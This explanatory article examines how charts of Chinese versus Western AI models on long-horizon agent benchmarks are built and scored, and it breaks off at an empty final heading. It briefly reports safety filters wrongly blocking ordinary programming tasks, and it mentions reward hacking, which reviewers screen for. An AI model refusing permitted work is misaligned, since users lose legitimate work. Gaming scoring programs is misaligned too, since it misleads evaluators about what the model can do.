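# Chinese and Western Frontier Models on Long-Horizon Agent Benchmarks: How the Gap Is Charted over Time

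## The models, the benchmarks and the progression charts

A progression chart plots AI models by release date and benchmark score, with a separate line for each group of models. The charts that draw the most attention have two lines, one for Chinese models and one for Western models. Readers use the distance between the lines to judge how far Chinese models trail the frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest measured capability at release.

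Officials care how far Chinese models trail American ones. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in late 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more. The lead shrank to months with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. In July 2026, after new releases from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Chow is right to hedge, since the same model can look weeks behind on one test and several months behind on another.

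### Agents and long tasks

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, using software called a harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request to use one. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the transcript and sends the transcript back. This loop continues until the model reports that the task is done or the run hits a limit on time, steps or money. If the transcript outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the harness may cut the oldest parts or have the model keep notes. A score on an agent benchmark therefore measures the model and the harness together.

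In a long-horizon agent benchmark, an agent works for hours or through a long simulated period, and its score depends on the final outcome. The most important example for these charts is Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, in which the agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its bank balance on the last day. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, the agent has to manage stock and prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of them adversarial, while deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. A run covers many millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, but the context window of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's flagship of July 2026, holds only one million. By December, an agent cannot have all of January's emails in its context window, so it depends on the notes it kept.

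Other long tasks run for hours of real time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a four-task test in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Each model worked alone in an identical sandbox (a sealed-off computer), where it had to measure the code, rewrite it and measure again.

Long tasks can separate models that score similarly on short ones, because small differences in per-step accuracy compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can never undo a mistake. It finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. A second agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes the short task 99% of the time and the long one 82% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the gap.

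### How a progression chart is built

A progression chart plots each model's score on a benchmark against its release date. It then divides the models into groups and keeps only those that scored higher than every earlier model in their group. This excludes most models. The interactive chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 models with downloadable weights, of which only 23 set a new best when they were released.

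Epoch AI draws its US–China chart in the same way, with one running best per country, but leaves out the first model on each side (LLaMA-65B for the United States, Baichuan1-7B for China). Its data begin in January 2023, and the first model in a dataset is the running best by default.

The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measured progress comes in steps, because a laboratory launches a model every few weeks at best and sometimes only after several months. Many chart-makers draw a smooth trend line over these steps, and people extend that line into the future.

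Even the release date takes some judgement. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024, but developers could not use it until 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI records both dates. The choice between them moves o3 by almost four months, which matters on a chart that measures a gap of months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is even harder to place. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of it from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April. scaling01 uses the April date, which is reasonable because nobody outside the laboratories knows when most other models were first in internal use. Progression charts therefore compare the models that laboratories have launched, which can lag well behind the ones they have internally.

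### The laboratories and their releases

Three companies make most of the models on the Western line. OpenAI makes the GPT models and also made the o-series (o1, o3 and their variants), Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. On the Chinese side, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) makes GLM, Alibaba makes Qwen, and DeepSeek makes the models of the same name. scaling01 fits individual trends for these seven laboratories, but not for Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, which also build large models in the United States.

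The table below sets eight Chinese releases beside Western models from around the same time. Most of the dates up to May 2026 come from Epoch AI, including the date for o1, which it lists among the successive record-holders on its index. The Western dates for the summer are calculated from scaling01's count of days before Kimi K3. For the autumn, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, names the models that Moonshot's newest release competed with, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a 17 November report on the two models that followed. For GLM-5.2, the table gives only a time by which it had been released.

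| Chinese model | Laboratory | Release | Western models around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | o1 (17 December 2024), o3-mini (31 January 2025) |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 22 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 11 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) |
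| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 April) |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | by mid-June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (9 June) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon (all earlier); Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 November) |

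Four of the models in the table came out within nine days in April 2026, so a chart made in the middle of that month could give quite a different impression from one made at the end.

Not every model in the table appears on every running best. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model capability that Epoch AI estimates statistically from many benchmarks. On the ECI, GLM-4.7 scores below DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out three weeks earlier, and GLM-5 scores below Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out two weeks earlier. Both GLM models are therefore missing from the Chinese line on that index, though they may well appear on another benchmark's line. The margins are well inside the uncertainty that Epoch AI reports for each model, but a running best doesn't factor in uncertainty, so even a slightly lower score leaves a model off the line.

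### Chinese against Western, open against closed

"Western" in these comparisons nearly always means American. Epoch AI reported at the end of 2025 that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had come from the United States. scaling01 leaves Europe out, arguing that it has the money and talent but has not seriously tried to compete. The French company Mistral appears in Epoch AI's data, well below the leaders. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because its headquarters are in London and its parent company is in California. Epoch AI's US–China table credits most Gemini models to the United States and the United Kingdom together, while its May 2026 table credits them to the United States alone. These choices do not currently affect the upper line, because the same models define it whether it is called "Western" or "American."

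The other common substitution, which does more damage, is to read a comparison of open-weight and closed models as a comparison of Chinese and Western ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People can use a closed model only through its maker's own apps or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. Readers misread many charts this way, and news reports often conflate the two comparisons. NDTV, for instance, described a study by the UK's AI Security Institute as showing Chinese open-weight models catching up with America's frontier systems.

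The habit is reasonable because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the American frontier stays closed, as Epoch AI notes. But the overlap has never been complete. According to SemiAnalysis, the first open model to approach the frontier was Llama 2, which the American company Meta released in 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models in more than five years, GeekWire reported. The larger one did not move the open-model line on the ECI, because Alibaba had released a stronger open model eleven days earlier.

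Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December as an open-weight model for software work and other agent tasks, and compared it with seven other open-weight models, only two of them from the Chinese laboratories above. Kimi K3.1 Pro still leads the open-weight models on most of the public benchmarks in that comparison, but Ergo leads on the coding test FrontierSWE v2. On a chart of that test, a line for open-weight models would now end at an American model, and a line for Chinese models would end lower, at a model from Z.ai. The result is Amazon's own and the margin is narrow, but it shows that the top open-weight model on a benchmark is not always Chinese.

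Alibaba also shows that the Chinese–Western split differs from the open–closed split. Its flagship Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026, has closed weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents this as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API. According to a Korean developers' forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first of the Max series with public weights. Alibaba's top model therefore went from closed to open and back to closed in about fourteen months, changing sides twice on an open–closed chart while staying on the Chinese line of a country chart. On the open–closed chart, Qwen4-Max would count as part of the group that China is supposed to be chasing. It may not have raised the top of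 the Chinese line yet, since Stan relays scores on the agent test Terminal-Bench 4.0 that put it behind Kimi K3.1.

An open–closed chart understates China's distance from the frontier when the best open-weight model is American, and overstates it when the best Chinese model is closed.

Past averages suggest how much this can matter. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the most capable models on the ECI by an average of three months since January 2023. It put the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 at seven months. The second average is more than twice the first, on the same index and over nearly the same period, even though Epoch AI says the China–US gap "closely resembles" the open–closed one. Meta is probably part of the reason, because its models helped keep the open–closed gap small while Chinese models were still far behind.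 No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on the index until May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. The two calculations may also use different rules for when one model has matched another, and the averages alone don't show how much each cause contributes.

The right grouping depends on the reader's concern. For concerns about what anybody can download, the open line is the relevant one, whatever country a model comes from. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report from October 2026 in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The danger would be the same if an American company had released the weights. For the question of whether export controls on chips are holding Chinese laboratories back, the relevant line is the Chinese one, which includes Qwen4-Max. Washington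 has both concerns, and the decisions Chow lists for it include how tightly to control access to frontier American models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home.

Whatever the grouping, readers want to know from the chart how large the gap is, whether it is shrinking, and whether it will close. Measuring its size requires only the latest models' scores and a rule for converting a score difference into months. Showing that it is shrinking requires repeating that measurement over many releases on an unchanged test. Predicting that it will close means extending the trend lines past the last model tested.

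## What long-horizon agent benchmarks score

Progression charts can plot scores in hours, percentages, rating points or dollars. A higher score nearly always means that a model did better on the test, but how much better depends on the kind of score. Any claim that a gap is closing therefore depends on the kind of score too. The dollar score of Vending-Bench 2 is the easiest to picture because it is the money in the bank at the end. Most long-horizon benchmarks have no such natural unit, so their makers had to construct one.

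### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work from the same instructions as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

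METR then runs each agent six times on every task and marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) has the formula, which simplifies to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

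Here t is the task length, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half for any β. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two changes the log-odds of success by the same amount as going from ten to twenty.

Under this formula, an agent with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task and an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). This agent's 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in reliability on shorter tasks if their β values differ.

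The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time that an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

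METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In July, scaling01 estimated that horizons on software tasks were doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold in a year. METR's original trend, published in March 2025 and going back to 2019, had a doubling time of about seven months.

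A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR cannot measure far beyond its longest tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The November update added much longer tasks, which should allow METR to measure longer horizons reliably.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, examined whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They dropped that assumption and estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose at a nearly steady rate outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

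This matters most for the early part of a chart. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released almost two years later, has one of about an hour, so much of the growth between them crossed the flat stretch. Today's frontier models are well past it. At their level, each doubling is probably worth about the same, at least up to the longest tasks in the old suite, which took no more than 30 hours.

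Time horizon estimates for individual models are very noisy. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this uncertainty to the shortage of very long tasks, guesswork about how long those tasks take humans, and the model's success on nearly every task. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

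A few tasks can change the result substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks on which the model did very well. An agent can also improve on every short task and get a lower 50% horizon, because of the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be so shallow to account for those failures. The 80% horizon nearly doubled.

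Some errors in time horizons cancel when models are compared. If all of METR's human times were double their true values, every horizon would double too, and the ratio between a Chinese and an American model would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which the same reasoning helps to explain.

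The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models themselves had not changed.

The suite also leaves out much of what people do at work. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity problems that a program can score. The November update included some tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

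Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% success, METR-style horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios include error in the extrapolation as well as the difference between tidy tasks and real ones, so they don't show that METR's own measurements are off by that much. They are still evidence against treating a 24-hour horizon as three days of an employee's work.

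Coverage is a more immediate problem for a chart comparing Chinese and Western models. METR has limited staff and does not promise to test every notable model. According to its log, it added Chinese models to the chart on only three occasions between March 2025 and May 2026, most recently Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. A line through so few points can miss most of the releases that raised the best Chinese score to date.

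### Percentage scores on tasks with long budgets

Many long-horizon benchmarks score how much of the work an agent completes within a fixed time limit, without timing humans on the same tasks.

FrontierSWE is one of the longest benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the current version, from September 2026, as 34 tasks in software implementation, performance engineering, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in the programming language Zig, and another is to train a weather forecasting model. An agent has up to 20 hours for each task and earns a score between 0 and 100%. Every model makes five attempts at each task at its maximum reasoning effort, in the benchmark's own minimal harness. The headline score is the mean of the five attempts, averaged over all tasks.

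Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete at a command line. In its original design, automated tests check the state of the machine after the agent stops, and the agent gets credit only if every test passes. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the testing company Artificial Analysis labels the current version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of "agentic coding & terminal use".

The meaning of a score increase depends on how tasks are marked. With all-or-nothing marking, a ten-point rise means that the agent finished another tenth of the tasks. FrontierSWE gives partial credit on 34 tasks, each worth about three points, so a three-point rise could come from one task going from zero to full marks or from small improvements on all of them. Readers need the scores for individual tasks to tell which happened.

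Percentage scores stop at 100, so equal gains in points don't always mean equal progress. An agent that goes from 50% to 60% raises its odds of success from 1 to 1.5, while one that goes from 90% to 95% gains half as many points but more than doubles its odds, from 9 to 19. Scores also bunch together at the bottom, where weak and very weak models both score close to zero. A trailing group can appear to be catching up with a leader only because the leader has few points left to gain.

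The time budget also shapes the score. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, studied this with a benchmark of 134 tasks, on which it ran five models for 12 hours at a time. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, as ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) reports:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (m / t)^β)

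S_max is the score the agent would approach with unlimited time, m is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β again sets the steepness.

Suppose β is 1 for two agents. The first has a ceiling of 60 and a halfway time of 2 hours. The second learns more slowly, with a halfway time of 8 hours, but has a ceiling of 80. The first leads by 51 to 48 after 12 hours, and the second leads by 57 to 55 after 20 hours. The curves cross at 16 hours, so a benchmark with a single time limit would show only one of these leads. *EdgeBench* lets agents submit work and receive feedback during a run, so its curves may not carry over exactly to tests without such feedback. Still, a lead on a test with a 20-hour budget could be larger, smaller or absent at 2 hours.

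Repeated attempts make a percentage steadier, but only up to a point, because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks the designers picked. If a model's scores on FrontierSWE's 34 tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error from this source is about 5 points (30 divided by the square root of 34), whether the model attempts each task five times or fifty. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, since a hard task tends to lower both scores. Even so, a lead of two or three points on 34 tasks is weak evidence of a lead on long software tasks in general.

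Percentage scores leave out anything the scoring program doesn't check. They also don't measure how hard a task is for a person, so a rise from 30% to 40% on FrontierSWE can't be converted into human working time. METR does the expensive work of timing people on tasks so that it can report results as lengths of time.

### Elo ratings

A report or slide deck often has no correct answer for a program to check, but a judge can compare two and say which is better. Elo ratings turn many of these comparisons into a single number for each model. Artificial Analysis uses them for GDPval-AA, its test of agents on real-world work tasks.

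On the conventional scale, a model rated d points above another has this expected win rate against it, with a draw counting as half a win:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

With a lead of 42 points, the higher-rated model should win about 56% of the comparisons, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−42/400)) ≈ 0.56. That is a modest edge over the 50% expected from equally good models. The expected win rate is 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400.

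Elo has no ceiling, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of winning by ten anywhere on the scale. But Elo measures the chance of winning, which can differ from the size of the improvement. If one model's reports were always slightly better than another's, and the judge always noticed, the first model would win every time and its lead would grow without limit as comparisons were added. Two models of very different quality could end up closer together if the judge were erratic.

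The starting point of the scale is also arbitrary. Interpreting an Elo rating of 1,500 requires knowing which models were in the pool and which one, if any, the tester held at a fixed rating as an anchor. Old and new models on a progression chart need to share a pool or an anchor, because otherwise the line can rise just because the opponents changed.

Ratings become less noisy as the number of comparisons grows. With 200 head-to-head matches between two equal models, the 95% margin on the win rate is about 7 percentage points, or roughly 48 Elo points. A true lead of 42 points, equivalent to a 56% win rate, could easily go undetected. Distinguishing 56% from 50% at the 95% level takes about 270 matches. Published ratings can be more precise than a single pairing allows, because they also use each model's results against many other models.

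Judges can prefer a well-formatted report to a more accurate one. On AA-Briefcase, another of its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis rates analysis and presentation separately. It also measures the share of a checklist that the work satisfied, converts the results into Elo through simulated matches, and combines them with the two ratings. This is a sensible precaution, but the combined score still depends on how each part is weighted.

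### Composite indexes

A composite score combines many benchmarks, so the quirks of any single one affect it less. The composites that chart-makers use most to compare Chinese and Western models are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the ECI, which combine their benchmarks in quite different ways.

Version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis. Four are agent benchmarks: AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, which covers workflows in business software. SciCode tests scientific coding, CritPt tests physics reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam tests both reasoning and knowledge. The others are GDP.pdf for professional documents, AA-LCR for reasoning over long texts, and AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers and penalises made-up ones.

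In July 2026, scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, and objected that the weights were hand-picked and that the scoring didn't account for difficulty. If one part has a weight of 10%, a ten-point gain on it raises the index by one point, whether the test is nearly solved or nearly impossible. A one-point gain on each of the ten parts has the same effect, so the total alone doesn't show whether a model improved a lot on one part or a little on all of them. scaling01 still finds that the rankings match users' experience well, and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That description is fair, since the makers chose the parts largely for their resemblance to paid work.

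The ECI has no hand-set weights. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the ECI the test-takers are models and each benchmark plays the part of a question. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, a, determines how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the observed scores at once.

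On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, for example, a model at 150 would score 50%, and models at 160, 170 and 180 would score 73%, 88% and 95%. These models are evenly spaced on the ECI, but the percentage gains between them shrink from 23 to 15 to 7 points. The index in effect corrects for this compression at the top of a percentage scale. scaling01 gives a real example from Anthropic's own version of the index, where GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has a difficulty of just under 130. Claude 3 Opus is slightly below that, so it should score a little under 50%, and its actual score was 50.4%.

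METR's curve belongs to the same family, with the logarithm of the time horizon as capability and the logarithm of the task's length as difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long people take, while the ECI infers it from the models' scores. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets the ECI include benchmarks of every sort, but that its unit has no meaning outside the index.

The method works even when some results are missing. If one model was tested only on an old benchmark and another only on a new one, a third model tested on both can link them. This lets the ECI cover years in which the useful benchmarks changed completely. A fixed-weight average needs a score, or a guess, for every benchmark it includes.

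The formula does not fix the scale's starting point or the size of a point, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is therefore the gap between Anthropic's best model of June 2024 and OpenAI's best of August 2025. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The scale has no upper limit. Equal steps mean equal progress in the sense that they raise the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, but only to the extent that one number can describe a model's capability.

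The scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These intervals overlap too much to rank the two models. Models with few results have even wider intervals, such as the 17-point interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index to new data. In an earlier table, whose latest models date from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the newer table, GPT-5.2 is narrowly ahead, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has gained almost two points. A trend drawn from the ECI should therefore use scores from a single edition.

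A single capability number also obscures specialization, because a model that is excellent at agent work and poor at mathematics can get the same score as an all-rounder. The ECI is only partly an index of agent ability. When scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3, only two of the benchmarks used, PostTrainBench and APEX-Agents, tested agents. The others included competition mathematics, science questions, factual recall and chess puzzles.

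The two composites still rank models fairly similarly. To convert one into the other, scaling01 first stretched the ends of the 0-to-100 Artificial Analysis scale, which cut the average error by 37%. The 80% interval for a single converted score was still more than seven points wide, so the conversion is adequate for filling a gap in a chart but too imprecise to show which of two close models is ahead.

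### Choosing a score

| Score | Upper limit | Do equal steps mean equal progress? | Noise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | None in principle, but the longest tasks set one in practice | Roughly, for each doubling above 30 minutes | Very high near the ceiling (5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6) | Messy work and judgement; many Chinese models |
| Percentage, as on FrontierSWE | 100% | No, points near either end are harder to compare | Several points when there are only a few dozen tasks | Performance at other time budgets; human difficulty |
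| Elo, as on GDPval-AA | None | Equal odds of winning, which may not mean equal gains in quality | About 48 points either way after 200 even matches | How much better the winner was |
| ECI | None | Yes, if one number can describe capability | About 3 points either way for leading models | Specialised strengths; most long agent tasks |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 100 | No, it depends on which parts rose | Less exposed to one odd result than a single test | The difficulty of each part |

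The choice of score should depend on the claim the chart is meant to support. For a claim about long agent tasks, the ECI is background evidence at best, however good its statistical properties are. A time horizon is the best choice if METR has tested recent models from both groups. If it hasn't, a percentage from a test such as FrontierSWE will do, as long as both groups' best models score well away from 0 and 100. Plotting the odds of success is better than plotting the raw percentage. For a claim about general capability, the ECI is the natural choice. Elo ratings and the Artificial Analysis index are good for ranking the models on sale today, but a narrowing gap on either is poor evidence of how far a trailing group has caught up.

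## Making the test runs comparable

Even a well-chosen score can mislead if the Chinese and Western models were tested under different conditions. The tester decides which harness and server to use, how long the model may think, and how many tries it gets. Any of these choices can move a score by several points, often as much as the gap on the chart.

### Developers' own results

When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Although K3 beat Sol on more than half of the benchmarks, Moonshot AI wrote in the same announcement that K3 still trailed both Sol and Fable 5 overall. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the models independently and also placed K3 behind both, with Fable 5 at 60, Sol at 59 and K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index.

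Counting wins gives every benchmark equal weight, so whoever picks the benchmarks decides how much each skill counts. Moonshot's list had 12 vision tests, 12 agentic tests, 8 coding tests and only 3 tests of knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 found no tests of long context, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics on it. More mathematics would probably have hurt K3's result, because on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

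Within weeks, K3's share of wins against Sol rose from 54% to 68%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the downloadable weights, lists scores for both models on 44 benchmarks, and K3 leads on 30. The number of agentic tests had grown from 12 to 22, and K3 beats Sol on 16 of the 21 that both models took. K3 wins only one of the four tests of knowledge and reasoning. At least eight of its 30 wins are by less than one percentage point, including 63.3 against 63.2 on a test of office documents.

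There is little sign that Moonshot favoured K3 in the tests it ran itself. For ten of the 44 benchmarks, it took every model's score from an outside tester. K3 leads Sol on seven of those ten and on 23 of the other 34, nearly the same share. The choice of benchmarks seems to have mattered more than who ran them. But Moonshot also chose which outside results to include, so those ten are not a neutral sample either.

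### Safety filters and fallbacks

Some American models refuse requests that their safety filters flag as dangerous, and the filters sometimes flag ordinary programming work. Fable 5 can also fall back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in its place. Moonshot's footnotes show how often this happened in its tests.

On Kimi Code Bench, Moonshot's in-house coding test, K3 scored 72.9 and Sol 64.8. Sol's cybersecurity filter blocked 10 of the 80 tasks. If those tasks were scored as zero, Sol averaged 64.8 / 0.875 ≈ 74 on the 70 tasks it attempted, slightly more than K3 averaged on all 80. Moonshot doesn't report K3's score on those 70 tasks, so this doesn't show that Sol did better, but the blocked tasks could account for K3's entire lead. Fable 5 fell back on 13 of the 80 tasks and refused one, but still scored higher than K3.

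Fallbacks were even more common on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software tasks, where they occurred on 35% of Fable 5's tasks. Fable 5 scored 35, against 42 for K3, and Moonshot acknowledges that the fallbacks may have lowered Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 scored 40 on its own, and combining it with a stronger model should not normally lower the score. Either the switch disrupted the work, the scores are noisy, or Fable 5 is unusually poor at this test. Whatever the cause, K3's seven-point lead is weak evidence that it is better at long software tasks.

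*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers chose between a "pure" evaluation of Fable 5, without help from Opus 4.8, and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index. The practical score is the right one for a buyer, who gets the filters along with the model, but it understates the American models' capabilities when used to measure how far behind Chinese laboratories are.

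Government testers can avoid the problem by testing models with their safeguards switched off. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American institutes that evaluate AI models, did this with the closed American models in their joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying. With the public safeguards on, the American models would probably have refused much of the work, and K3 might have outscored them.

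### Who served the model

Testers often run an open-weight model through a third-party provider instead of its maker's API. The results can differ a lot even when the weights are the same.

Andon Labs got different results from Kimi K2 Thinking on Vending-Bench, the forerunner of Vending-Bench 2, depending on which API it used. It first ran the model through a third party's API, then switched to Moonshot's own after a suggestion that this would improve tool calling. Diakov reports that the first run ended close to other open-weight models, while the rerun finished above all of them and above the human baseline. The rerun would have raised the Chinese line on a progression chart even though the model was the same.

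Chance may explain some of that rise, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found similar effects in a systematic test. It ran three open models from their official weights on its own machines and compared these reference copies with the same models at commercial providers. On a tool-calling test, some providers' versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference copy. For GLM-5.2, the providers with the tightest output limits scored at most half as high as the reference copy on hard science questions, because the limits cut the model off before it finished reasoning. But most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy.

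Tool calling is especially fragile because the provider's software has to turn the model's text into a command for the harness. If the software parses the format incorrectly, the tool doesn't run, even if the request was sensible. This fault has many chances to occur in a long agent run. Providers may also save money by quantizing the model, storing its parameters at lower precision.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so bad hosting lowers their scores more often than those of Western models and makes the gap look too large. A Chinese developer's choice of favourable benchmarks makes the gap look too small. A chart that mixes both kinds of result can therefore overstate or understate the gap.

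### Harness, effort and cost

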